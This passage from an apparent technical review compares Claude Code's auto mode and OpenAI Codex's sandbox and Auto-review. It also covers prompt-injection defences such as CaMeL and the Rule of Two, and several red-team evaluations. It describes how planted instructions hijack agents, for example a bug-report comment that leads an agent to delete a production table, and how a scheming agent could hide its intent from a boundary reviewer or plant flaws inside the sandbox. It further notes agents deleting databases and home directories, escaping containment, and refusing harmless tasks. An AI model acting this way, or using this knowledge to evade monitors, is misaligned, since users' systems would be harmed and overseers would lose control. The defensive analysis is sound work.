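Their experiments also cast doubt on Anthropic's claim that the reviewer rarely needs to see results. In a common test procedure with nine models, reviewers that knew the permitted scope but not the results missed 60% of unauthorized job cancellations, compared with 4% when they also had the results. A reviewer that can't look up job 4127 can't tell whether the agent is allowed to cancel it. Giving the reviewer the raw results would expose it to planted instructions, so it may be better for Claude Code to look up the job's owner itself,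 as it already does with uncommitted work.

### People and auto mode on the same commands

In August 2026 Anthropic published a direct comparison of auto mode and human reviewers. It had hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it was harmless because only the text had changed. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), and auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 (89%).

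The published figures are enough to work out how the two overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 of the commands, or 89.6%, which is barely better than auto mode alone. If people and the model missed things independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, but they caught only six. The commands that got past the model seem to have been harder for people too, so a human is not a fully independent second reviewer.

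The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. The testers' decline is the clearest evidence of approval fatigue in the study, because it compares people doing the same task and doesn't depend on how cautious they were to begin with.

The 13.6% is less reliable as a guide to real work. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had nothing of their own to lose. A developer whose own database is at stake would presumably read more carefully, though one who has been approving prompts for months might not. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the study didn't test the question of consent behind most of auto mode's misses in March. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it sells Claude Code, was announcing auto mode as the new default,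 and reports that auto mode users at its business customers ship about 25% more pull requests. Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

People did far better in an independent study the same month. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Those asked to approve or reject every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. But they saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and seven were overreach. Claude Code users see hundreds of technical prompts, nearly all harmless. The overreach in Yan's study was also milder, such as adding $12 of travel insurance, so some participants may have approved it because they liked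 the idea.

For another group in that study, a model screened the actions first and referred the doubtful ones to the participant. The model referred all seven cases of overreach, but participants approved 46% of them. A reviewer that refers every doubtful action to a person is therefore limited by that person's judgment. Auto mode avoids much of this limitation by blocking the action and letting the agent look for another way. It prompts the user only after repeated blocks.

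### Flagged sessions and outside attacks

Anthropic also looked at harm in real use. From May to June 2026, it took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data, and had a model grade how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

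This weakly supports the August experiment. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in experience or in the kind of work they did. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic did not say how often it flagged sessions in each mode. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, the share of all sessions with serious harm would be 0.063% for manual approval and 0.072% for auto mode, and auto mode's advantage would disappear. There is no particular reason to expect flagging rates to differ that much, but the published figures don't rule it out.

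Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode against deliberate attacks in a two-week pilot. It inserted synthetic harmful actions into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of those that got through. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a repository was public. Apollo then tested again with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened reviewer caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

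Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% includes the attacks Anthropic had worked from, so the rate on unseen attacks alone may be slightly higher. If that rate also started at 12%, the two changes imply it fell to just under 8%. Anthropic cautions that the 7% is not the miss rate on real work, since the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no rates but lists design questions that the pilot raised. One is what it means for a user to authorize an action during a task that runs for days. Another is how much context the reviewer should see, because more context helps it decide but also costs more and increases the risk of prompt injection. Anthropic's own misses and the AmPermBench results point to the same two problems.

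### Current defaults and production changes

Auto mode became the default on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. Since version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, it has been the starting mode on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. Unattended runs and programs built on Anthropic's developer kit start in manual mode. In those cases, any action that needs approval fails unless the developer has arranged for something to approve it. Sessions also start in manual mode for organizations with Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law. A project cannot switch its users to auto mode, because Claude Code ignores that setting in a project's files, as the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) also notes.

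In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. In August, alongside the study in which people did badly, it still advised users to review high-stakes production changes themselves. This advice doesn't contradict the study, which measured people who were clicking through a stream of prompts. Someone who stops to check one production change knows that it matters, and may know things about the system that auto mode's reviewer cannot see.

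Some customers already work this way. According to Vorwerck, an engineer at Gusto, a business software company, turns off auto mode and checks each action by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. At Nuro, engineers use deny rules to block the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletes, so that these never reach the reviewer.

An ask rule is more dependable than switching modes by hand, which the user has to remember to do. The rule forces a prompt for a particular kind of command while auto mode handles the rest. The user then sees few prompts, each about something important, which should help with fatigue. But an ask rule, like a deny rule, can miss a command written in another form, so for anyone who needs a firmer checkpoint, Anthropic suggests a hook that inspects the full command.

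## Codex: a sandbox with a reviewer at its edge

In auto mode, a reviewer model checks most shell commands before they run, whereas OpenAI's Codex runs most commands without review in a sandbox that limits the damage they can do. The agent needs approval only for actions the sandbox doesn't allow. In April 2026 OpenAI added Auto-review, in which a reviewer model gives or refuses that approval in place of the user.

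### Two separate settings

The sandbox mode determines what a command can technically do, such as where it can write and whether it can reach the network. The approval policy determines when the agent has to ask. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists three common modes:

- Read-only: Codex can look at files but needs approval to edit them or run commands.
- Workspace-write: Codex can also edit files and run routine commands in the workspace, which is the project folder plus the computer's temporary folders. This is the usual mode for local work.
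- Full access: Codex runs with no file or network limits. The setting's actual name is "danger-full-access".

The effect of each setting depends on the other. If the approval policy is "never", Codex in read-only mode can only read files, which suits an unattended job that writes a report. The same policy with full access removes both safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol deleted people's home directories mostly in sessions without a sandbox or automatic review.

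In the two sandboxed modes, the operating system enforces the limits, and every program that a command starts inherits them. The limits on writing are strict, but by default Codex can read files almost anywhere on the computer (Wiesen, *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*). A command could therefore read a private key in the user's home directory. It couldn't send the key anywhere, because network access is off by default.

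Turning on network access weakens this protection more than a user might expect. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that commands then have unrestricted outbound access, unless the user also turns on a proxy that only allows listed domains. Web search is separate, and by default Codex searches an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. This reduces the risk of planted instructions but doesn't eliminate it.

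Some folders stay read-only even inside the workspace. One is .git, which holds the project's history, so a command in the sandbox cannot destroy the record the user would need to undo its mistakes. Another is .codex, which holds the project's Codex settings. The drawback is that an ordinary commit writes to .git and so presumably needs permission to leave the sandbox.

OpenAI has changed several of these settings during 2026. Under an approval policy called "untrusted", Codex asked the user before running any command outside a trusted set, even one that the sandbox would have contained. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) reports that OpenAI has retired this policy. Under the remaining policy, "on-request", Codex asks only before the agent crosses the sandbox boundary. Users who want a checkpoint inside the sandbox now have to write a rule, such as one requiring approval before every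 commit.

The same post reports that Codex's sandboxes now fail closed, which normally means that a command doesn't run if the sandbox can't start. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, Claude Code instead shows a warning and runs the command without a sandbox by default, although an organization can change this.

A newer system, permission profiles, is still in beta. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles that allow reading, allow writing or deny access for each path, so a user can make a project writable but keep the passwords in its .env files unreadable. This closes much of the gap in the default limits on reading. But profiles don't combine with the older settings. If any configuration file that Codex loads still sets a sandbox mode, Codex normally uses that mode and ignores the profile, so a user could write a careful profile and get no protection from it.

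### One request through Auto-review

Take the earlier example of an agent that wants to delete a database table because it thinks the table is making the tests fail. Suppose the database is on a remote server, and the user has chosen workspace-write, on-request approvals and Auto-review. Going by OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the request would be handled like this:

1. The agent's command cannot reach the database, because the sandbox has no network access. The agent asks to run it outside the sandbox.
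2. Codex sends the request to a reviewer, which is itself a Codex agent with the single job of judging such requests. Other triggers include edits outside the workspace, blocked network connections, and calls to outside tools that need approval.
3. The reviewer receives the exact request and a shortened transcript. This has the user's messages, the agent's visible progress updates, and relevant tool calls with their results. It does not include the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can run read-only checks to fill in missing context, but rarely does.
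4. The reviewer weighs the risk against what the user authorized. A low-risk or medium-risk action can go ahead if the policy allows it. A high-risk one also needs enough authorization from the user, and the reviewer denies any critical-risk action. Deleting a table is hard to reverse and the user asked only for passing tests, so a denial seems likely.
5. Codex returns the denial to the agent with the reason. It tells the agent not to seek the same result by a workaround, and to continue only with a "materially safer alternative" or else stop and ask the user.
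6. If the reviewer denies three requests in a row, or ten of the last 50, Codex stops the turn, meaning the agent's work on the user's latest message. The second limit catches an agent whose denied requests are scattered among approved ones.

The action doesn't run if the reviewer fails, times out, or returns an unreadable answer. After a timeout, Codex tells the agent that the timeout alone doesn't mean the action was unsafe.

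The user can override a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

Codex differs most from auto mode in what the reviewer sees. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the results of its actions, while OpenAI leaves both in, apart from the hidden reasoning. Codex's reviewer can therefore see the lookup that shows whose job number 4127 is, and Yang and colleagues found that this information matters a great deal in judging cancellations. But the reviewer also has to resist any instructions hidden in those results, and the agent's account of what it is doing may sway it.

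### The same permissions, a different reviewer

OpenAI describes Auto-review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Switching it on doesn't add writable folders, turn on the network or unprotect .git, and the agent still needs approval for the same actions.

That is right about the settings, but an approved command has the same effect whoever approved it, so the harm an agent can do still depends on how readily the reviewer approves things. If a request comes while the user is asleep, a manual prompt waits, while Auto-review might approve the action. But many users wouldn't read manual prompts carefully anyway. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives frustration with prompts as a reason people switch to full access, which is clearly less restrictive than Auto-review.

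Codex also lets users write rules that allow certain commands to run outside the sandbox without going to the reviewer. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a sizable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file always allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with no sandbox and no approvals. OpenAI recommends narrow rules, such as one that allows a project's test command. It also recommends extending the sandbox to include folders the agent regularly needs, so that fewer harmless requests reach the reviewer.

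### OpenAI's 10,000 actions

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how this works in practice with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use of Codex:

| | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer | 720 |
| – approved | 713 |
| – denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| – denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Codex interrupted someone three times with Auto-review, compared with the 720 times it would have done so with manual approval. That is 240 times less often, in line with OpenAI's general figure of roughly 200. OpenAI notes that the proportions depend on the work and the sandbox's setup.

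The snapshot is good evidence that Auto-review is convenient, but it provides little evidence about safety because it doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions the reviewer should have denied, or whether any of the 9,280 did harm inside the sandbox.

The seven denials don't show that the reviewer stopped anything dangerous either. In a separate sample of real requests that users had approved, the reviewer denied 0.9%. At that rate, it would deny six or seven of 720 requests even if users would have approved all of them. Some of those denials may have been correct, since people approve things they shouldn't.

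### Tests on dangerous actions

OpenAI tested safety separately, because its ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous actions to measure how many the reviewer catches:

| Test | Denied | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Overreach | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| Prompt injection: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets, uploading data | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Prompt injection: all categories, including deletion and tampering | 90.2% | 9.8% |
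| MonitoringBench, hard version | 96.1% | 3.9% |

The overreach and prompt injection cases are synthetic. The overreach set covers unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. Synthetic cases may be easier than real ones if they make clear what the user authorized, since reviewers struggle most when that is unclear. Anthropic's 17% miss rate for auto mode came from real overreach, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's 9.7% to decide which reviewer is better.

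OpenAI's headline catch rate for prompt injection is 99.3%, but a footnote gives 90.2% when deletion and tampering are included. That makes the miss rate 14 times as high, 9.8% instead of 0.7%. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer mostly allowed the additional cases because they were not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. If so, some of the cases don't belong in the test and the true miss rate is below 9.8%. But deleting data is one of the main things people fear from a coding agent, so a separate figure for serious deletions would have been useful.

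In MonitoringBench, the reviewer passes if it would deny at least one action in a recorded run, so a run can count as caught even if the reviewer would have allowed an earlier harmful step. OpenAI says it used both existing and synthetic tests but doesn't say which kind MonitoringBench is.

None of these figures comes with a sample size. They also come from fixed sets of cases, so an attacker who adapts may do better. OpenAI's human and automated testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. The company was fixing these weaknesses, but it doesn't expect this kind of system to offer firm guarantees.

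### Scheming

Trębacz and colleagues also warn against treating Auto-review as protection against scheming, in which a rogue agent strategically hides its intent and tries to look cooperative. They note that such an agent may do harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions, or may make a harmless-looking request to leave the sandbox.

The first gap is large, since 92.8% of actions in the snapshot never reached the reviewer. Most of a coding agent's work is writing code, which it does inside the sandbox. If the agent deliberately put a flaw in that code, no request to cross the boundary would reveal it, and the flaw would do its damage later, when a person released the code to production.

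The reviewer can still stop a rogue agent if the action itself is plainly dangerous. For example, it should deny an upload of a private key to an unknown server, whatever the agent's motive. But many actions have both innocent and harmful uses, and an agent that hides its intent can limit itself to those. The reviewer also sees the agent's progress updates, so the agent can use them to supply the innocent explanation. The 90.3% and 99.3% figures don't apply here, because no scheming model chose the test cases.

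OpenAI responds by adding other methods, including chain-of-thought monitoring, which searches a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent. Logs help too, since they also cover what happens inside the sandbox. Codex doesn't export them by default, but OpenAI (2026) exports them for its own staff. When security software flags something odd that Codex did on a laptop, an AI system reads the log, including the original request and the approval decisions. It passes its analysis to the security team, who decide whether the action was normal behavior, a harmless mistake or something worse. This review happens after the action, and only if there was an alert.

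### The aim of employee-level permissions

In the same post as the warning about scheming, Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI should aim for agents that people can trust with "the same level of permissions as employees", though they say this is not yet the case. The heading places the goal in the far future, but they add in a half-joking footnote that this could mean "as soon as late-2026".

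As of late 2026, OpenAI still relies on containment. In May, it described how its staff use Codex. Employees could choose read-only or workspace-write mode but not full access, and Codex needed approval to contact unfamiliar domains. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, November 2026) still describes a sandbox with file and network limits that the user controls. Bolin calls training and alignment the foundation of OpenAI's approach and the sandbox an additional layer. For agents that run continuously, OpenAI uses the sandbox and Auto-review, gives the agent a separate identity, and monitors what it does.

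The goal is compatible with the warning, but achieving it depends on solving the problem described in the warning. An agent with an employee's permissions could do far more without asking, so a reviewer at the boundary would see even less of its work. OpenAI would need strong evidence that the agent isn't hiding its intent, and Auto-review can't provide that.

It also matters which employee's permissions the company has in mind. A well-run company doesn't let one engineer delete a production database and its backups without a colleague's approval. Giving agents the same permissions with the same checks would be a much smaller step than giving them full access to everything an engineer can reach. According to the Financial Times, Kiro had an engineer's permissions without those checks.

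### What a sandbox guarantees

The operating system blocks a write outside the workspace whether the agent confused two folders, followed a planted instruction or meant to destroy the files. Willison (2026) writes in *External sandboxes for coding agents* that auto mode and Auto-review appear to work well, but points out that both depend on a model judging each action correctly, while a sandbox doesn't. He considers this difference most important for people who use smaller, cheaper models, which make more mistakes and are easier to hijack.

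Only limits enforced by something outside the agent's control have this property. OpenAI's first sandbox for Windows controlled file writes through the operating system, but it discouraged network use mainly by changing settings that programs normally respect. Wiesen calls that part "advisory". Malicious code could ignore the settings, and so would many well-meant programs that handle their own connections, so the weakness would have mattered even if every agent were cooperative. OpenAI replaced the settings with a firewall rule, which required separate Windows accounts for Codex's commands and an administrator's permission at setup.

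An enforced limit still allows harm within it. In workspace-write mode, an agent can delete every project file outside the protected folders. The user can recover whatever is in the git history, but not uncommitted work. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can also let data out. Claude Code's filter relies on the host name that a program supplies, so code in the sandbox may even be able to reach hosts that the user never approved.

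The sandbox or the operating system beneath it may also have bugs, and in July 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke out of containment during the Hugging Face incident. Some weaknesses are documented. For example, OpenAI says its check on where a domain name really leads is only a best effort, and recommends stronger network controls for anyone who expects a hostile network. An adversarial agent may look for such flaws, which a mistake-prone agent would rarely run into.

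Some of an agent's tools don't run in the sandbox. In Claude Code, the sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, but not the built-in file tools or control of the user's screen. Codex can use tools from outside services, and it always asks before making a call that is labeled destructive. This safeguard depends on the tool's developer having labeled it correctly.

Credentials inside the sandbox are the last gap, and probably the one users can do most about. OpenAI warns in its documentation about running Codex with full access inside a development container, an isolated environment that holds a project and its tools. The container protects the rest of the computer, but a malicious project can steal anything inside it, including Codex's own login. The cloud version of Codex makes configured secrets available during environment setup and removes them before the agent starts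 work.

Willison's prototypes keep keys out of the sandbox. A proxy outside it adds the key to requests for particular hosts, so the agent can use a service without seeing the key. This prevents theft of the key but not its misuse. If PocketOS had put its Railway token behind such a proxy, the agent couldn't have copied the token, but a request to delete the volume would still have worked unless the proxy also restricted which requests it forwarded.

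## Agents hijacked by instructions planted in what they read

A coding agent reads a lot of material that its user didn't write, such as bug reports, web pages and other people's code. Attackers can plant instructions in this material, which is called prompt injection, and a hijacked agent carries out those instructions with its user's access.

### How data becomes an instruction

The harness gives the model the user's request, the contents of files and the output of commands as one long sequence of text. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models will follow instructions anywhere in that text and cannot reliably tell which ones came from the user. Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs part of someone's input as a command.

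Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug from a public issue tracker:

1. The agent fetches the bug report, and the harness adds the whole page to the conversation.
2. In one comment, a stranger has written that the fix requires deleting a certain table from the production database.
3. The model takes this to be part of the task and writes the command.
4. The harness runs the command with the developer's credential. The database accepts it because the credential is genuine.

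A current model would probably ignore an attempt this crude, so attackers disguise their instructions better. They can also plant them in many other places. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists repositories, pull requests, git histories, replies from outside tools, and instruction files such as CLAUDE.md. Instruction files are especially useful to an attacker because the agent is supposed to obey them.

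### The confused deputy

This kind of failure is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user did not have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

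Hardy considered having the compiler check file names, but found no check that worked. Some users might have good reason to write to the system directory, so the compiler couldn't refuse every file there. If it refused only the billing file, other sensitive files would remain exposed, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. A list of forbidden commands for a coding agent has a similar weakness.

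According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, the system and the user, and no way to specify which one to use. His solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would pass it another for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file could not pass the compiler a capability for it.

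An attacker who hijacks an agent can choose a table to delete and use the agent's authority to delete it. The database checks only whether the agent's account has permission to delete the table, which it does, so the check doesn't stop the attack. Hardy's solution partly applies here. A company can give the agent a separate credential for each task that works only on what the task needs. An agent fixing a display bug then couldn't delete a production table.

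But Hardy's compiler ran fixed code, which would always have sent the debugging output to the file the user supplied. A coding agent decides how to use its credentials as it works, and the attacker's text can influence that decision. If the task requires write access to production, a narrow credential can't ensure that the agent uses it for the user's purposes.

### Which safeguards against mistakes still work

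Narrow credentials limit the damage from a hijacked agent as well as from a mistake-prone one. NVIDIA recommends starting each sandbox with few or no secrets and adding only those the task requires. An attacker who takes control of the agent then gets only those secrets.

Blocking harmful effects also still works. NVIDIA's red team, whose job is to attack AI systems in order to find their weaknesses, considers three such limits mandatory:

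- Block network connections except to approved destinations. This makes it harder to send out stolen data or control the computer remotely.
- Block writes outside the project folder. Some files there, such as shell startup files, run automatically and could start an attacker's code later.
- Block the agent from changing its own configuration, even inside the project and even if the user would approve the change.

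The last limit, on changes to the agent's own settings, matters more against attackers than against accidents. A mistake-prone agent seldom has a reason to edit them, but an attacker's change can outlast the session and affect everyone who copies the repository.

Safeguards that depend on the agent's cooperation lose much of their value once the agent is hijacked. For example, Auto mode and Auto-review tell the agent not to work around a refusal, but a hijacked agent may follow the attacker's instructions instead.

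Lists of known bad commands also become less useful, because an attacker can write the same command in a different form. NVIDIA sees such lists mainly as a backup in case the sandbox is misconfigured.

Remembered approvals have a similar problem. Once a user has allowed an agent to edit a startup file, letting it do so again is a fairly small risk as long as the agent is working for the user. But a remembered approval would also let a hijacked agent plant code there without asking, so NVIDIA wants users to approve each exception to the sandbox separately.

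### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Some designs assume that an attacker will sometimes succeed in hijacking the agent, and try to limit the harm that follows. Willison advises users never to combine three things in one agent, which he calls the lethal trifecta:

- access to private data
- exposure to content that an attacker could have written
- a way to send information out

An agent with all three can find private data and send it to an attacker. A single tool may provide all three. For example, GitHub's official connection for AI agents could read private repositories and public issues, which anyone can write, and could open pull requests that others could see. Willison has collected dozens of reported cases in well-known products, and says vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route through which data could leave. They apparently found this easier than making the model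 ignore planted instructions.

The trifecta is about theft, however. An agent that cannot send anything out may still delete a database because an attacker told it to. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this as well. Under the rule, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
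- C: it can change things or communicate externally

Meta gives the example of an internal coding agent that can access and change some production systems. Because it can do both, it must not also process untrusted input. Meta suggests filtering everything the agent reads by who wrote it, and having people review material that the filter wrongly excludes.

Such a filter would exclude a lot of what coding agents normally read, including public bug reports and probably the documentation of many open-source packages. Meta acknowledges that some uses in high demand will be hard to fit into the rule. If an agent needs all three properties, Meta requires human approval or another reliable check. But Anthropic's August study suggests that human approval may not be reliable.

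An agent can also change configuration during a session. It might start by browsing the web with no access to internal systems, then lose the ability to communicate externally before it gains access to them. This stops it from sending out what it finds there, but the attacker's text may still be in its context. If the agent then writes code, someone should review that code before releasing it.

Meta says the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes. The PocketOS agent, for example, had read nothing from an attacker as far as is known, so it had only B and C and complied with the rule when it deleted the production database.

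### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, is meant to let an agent work with untrusted data without that data controlling what the agent does. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models. The planner (the "privileged" model) receives the user's request but never the untrusted data, which goes to a reader (the "quarantined" model) that cannot use any tools.

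Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives an example in which a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about a meeting. CaMeL handles it like this:

1. The planner writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts an address from it and sends the reminder to that address. It has not seen the email.
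2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it where the planner can't see it.
3. The reader extracts the address. Its answer has to be in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter labels the address as derived from the email and therefore untrusted.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the user's security policy. If the address is a known one, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the interpreter can ask the user.

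If the email also contains an instruction to forward the user's whole inbox to an attacker, the instruction has no effect because the program has no step that forwards the inbox. A subtler attacker might get the reader to return the attacker's address as Bob's. Willison's original proposal had no defense against this, but CaMeL's policy check would detect that the address was unknown.

This restores a fixed program that determines how each permission is used, which Hardy's compiler had and a coding agent lacks. CaMeL also borrows the word "capability", but uses it for labels that record where data came from and who may read it.

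The main cost is that agents complete fewer tasks. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured this in systems where one agent delegates work to others. Their first benchmark, AssetOpsBench, has 112 usable tasks about industrial equipment. The second, MultiAgentDojo, has 97 tasks involving office work, messaging, banking and travel. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack, first without CaMeL and then with CaMeL on every agent:

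| Model | AssetOpsBench: without | With CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo: without | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4 | 67.0 | 69.1 | 53.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 86.6 | 73.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2 | 64.3 | 78.4 | 38.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9 | 55.4 | 76.3 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3 | 20.5 | 27.8 | 13.4 |

Fable 5's scores on MultiAgentDojo are low partly because it refused many harmless tasks. On the 45 tasks it did not refuse, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with it. Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that the drop in performance from using CaMeL tends to be smaller for more capable models. The trend is not very regular, though, since Fable 5's performance dropped more than GPT-4.1's on AssetOpsBench.

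CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate on MultiAgentDojo from 12.9% to 0.2%. But two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accounted for 94% of the successful attacks without CaMeL. Fable 5's rate fell only from 1.5% to zero, and GPT-5.5's was already zero. Judged by this benchmark alone, CaMeL would hardly be worth its drawbacks for the newer models, so the case for it depends on attacks that the benchmark doesn't include.

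Full protection probably reduces task completion more than the table shows, because Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any security policies. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed. In a test reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. SecureClaw, the paper's own system, completed 59. The adaptation may explain some of that gap.

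Coding might be harder still. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, most of the failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. In coding, the next step often depends on an error message or the contents of a file. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem with agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner has to write branches in advance for whatever might appear. Its programs had about 41 tool calls on average, compared with five for CaMeL on a simpler benchmark, and the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. None of these benchmarks is designed to test programming, so it remains unclear how much CaMeL would reduce a coding agent's performance.

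CaMeL also leaves some ways for an attacker to influence the agent. Planted text cannot add a step to the program, but it can affect which existing branch the program takes. If the planner writes "delete the table if the bug report says it is obsolete", anyone who can edit the report can have the table deleted. Users have to write and maintain policies to prevent this, and a policy that often asks for approval will tire them. The guarantee may also fail when one agent passes text to another, unless the label marking it as untrusted goes with it. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a version that keeps the label, and no attack in their tests succeeded against it.

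Keeping data from the planner can make honest mistakes more likely. In several of Peters-Gill and colleagues' runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones instead. The planner had already written the program and never saw the result, so the program carried on. Auto mode's reviewer has a related problem because it doesn't see results either.

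### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

Auto mode is less restrictive than CaMeL. It lets the agent read untrusted text and decide what to do next, while a separate check scans the text and warns the agent if the text looks like an attack. The reviewer model then evaluates the agent's actions.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to test how well this resists prompt injection. Trajectory Labs used the latest public versions of Claude Code and Codex as of July 17, 2026. It wrote 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times, making 720 attempts. An attack counted as successful if it would have led to irreversible harm in real use, such as data theft, financial fraud or phishing for credentials.

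| Product and mode | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% |
| Claude Code, approvals off | Anthropic's latest models | 0.09% on average |
| Codex, Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% |
| Codex, full access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% |

These results are better evidence about the models than about auto mode. If the 0.09% covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, which left auto mode almost nothing to stop. Auto-review and the sandbox had more attacks to stop, and reduced the successes against GPT-5.6 Sol by 69%, from 137 to 42. That reduction is well below the 90.2% of actions that Auto-review denied in OpenAI's broadest injection test, but the two figures measure different things, since some harmful actions may never have reached the reviewer.

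The comparison between the companies has several weaknesses. Both products used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, so the evaluation left out the safeguards in each company's own browser tools. OpenAI's model did worse on browser tasks, where those safeguards might have helped. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

Trajectory Labs had optimized the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so, as Anthropic points out, every model in the evaluation faced unseen attacks. This is a fair way to compare models, but nobody adjusted the attacks after seeing how the tested models responded, as a real attacker could.

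Ten runs of one scenario are not independent tests, so it is safer to count scenarios than runs. With no successes in 72 scenarios, attacks of the same kind could still succeed in up to about 4% of similar scenarios (the 95% upper limit). Willison wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found a working attack on auto mode outside the tested set, though Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, agrees that it was not a classic prompt injection.

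### Why a fixed test cannot bound an adaptive attacker

A fixed test estimates the average success rate of the attacks in it, but an attacker needs only one attack that works. If 999 out of 1,000 possible attacks always fail and one always succeeds, the average success rate is 0.1%, but anyone who finds the successful attack can use it every time. A test with a few dozen of these attacks would most likely miss it and measure a success rate of zero.

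This is why Willison considers catching 95% of attacks a failing grade for a security filter. If each new attack has an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 20 has a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure may do better.

Attackers who can retry are a threat even when a single attempt rarely works. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in one benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt. Repetition alone could explain the increase, since 100 independent attempts at 0.1% each would succeed at least once 9.5% of the time. An attacker with more attempts or better methods could exceed the 5–6% rate.

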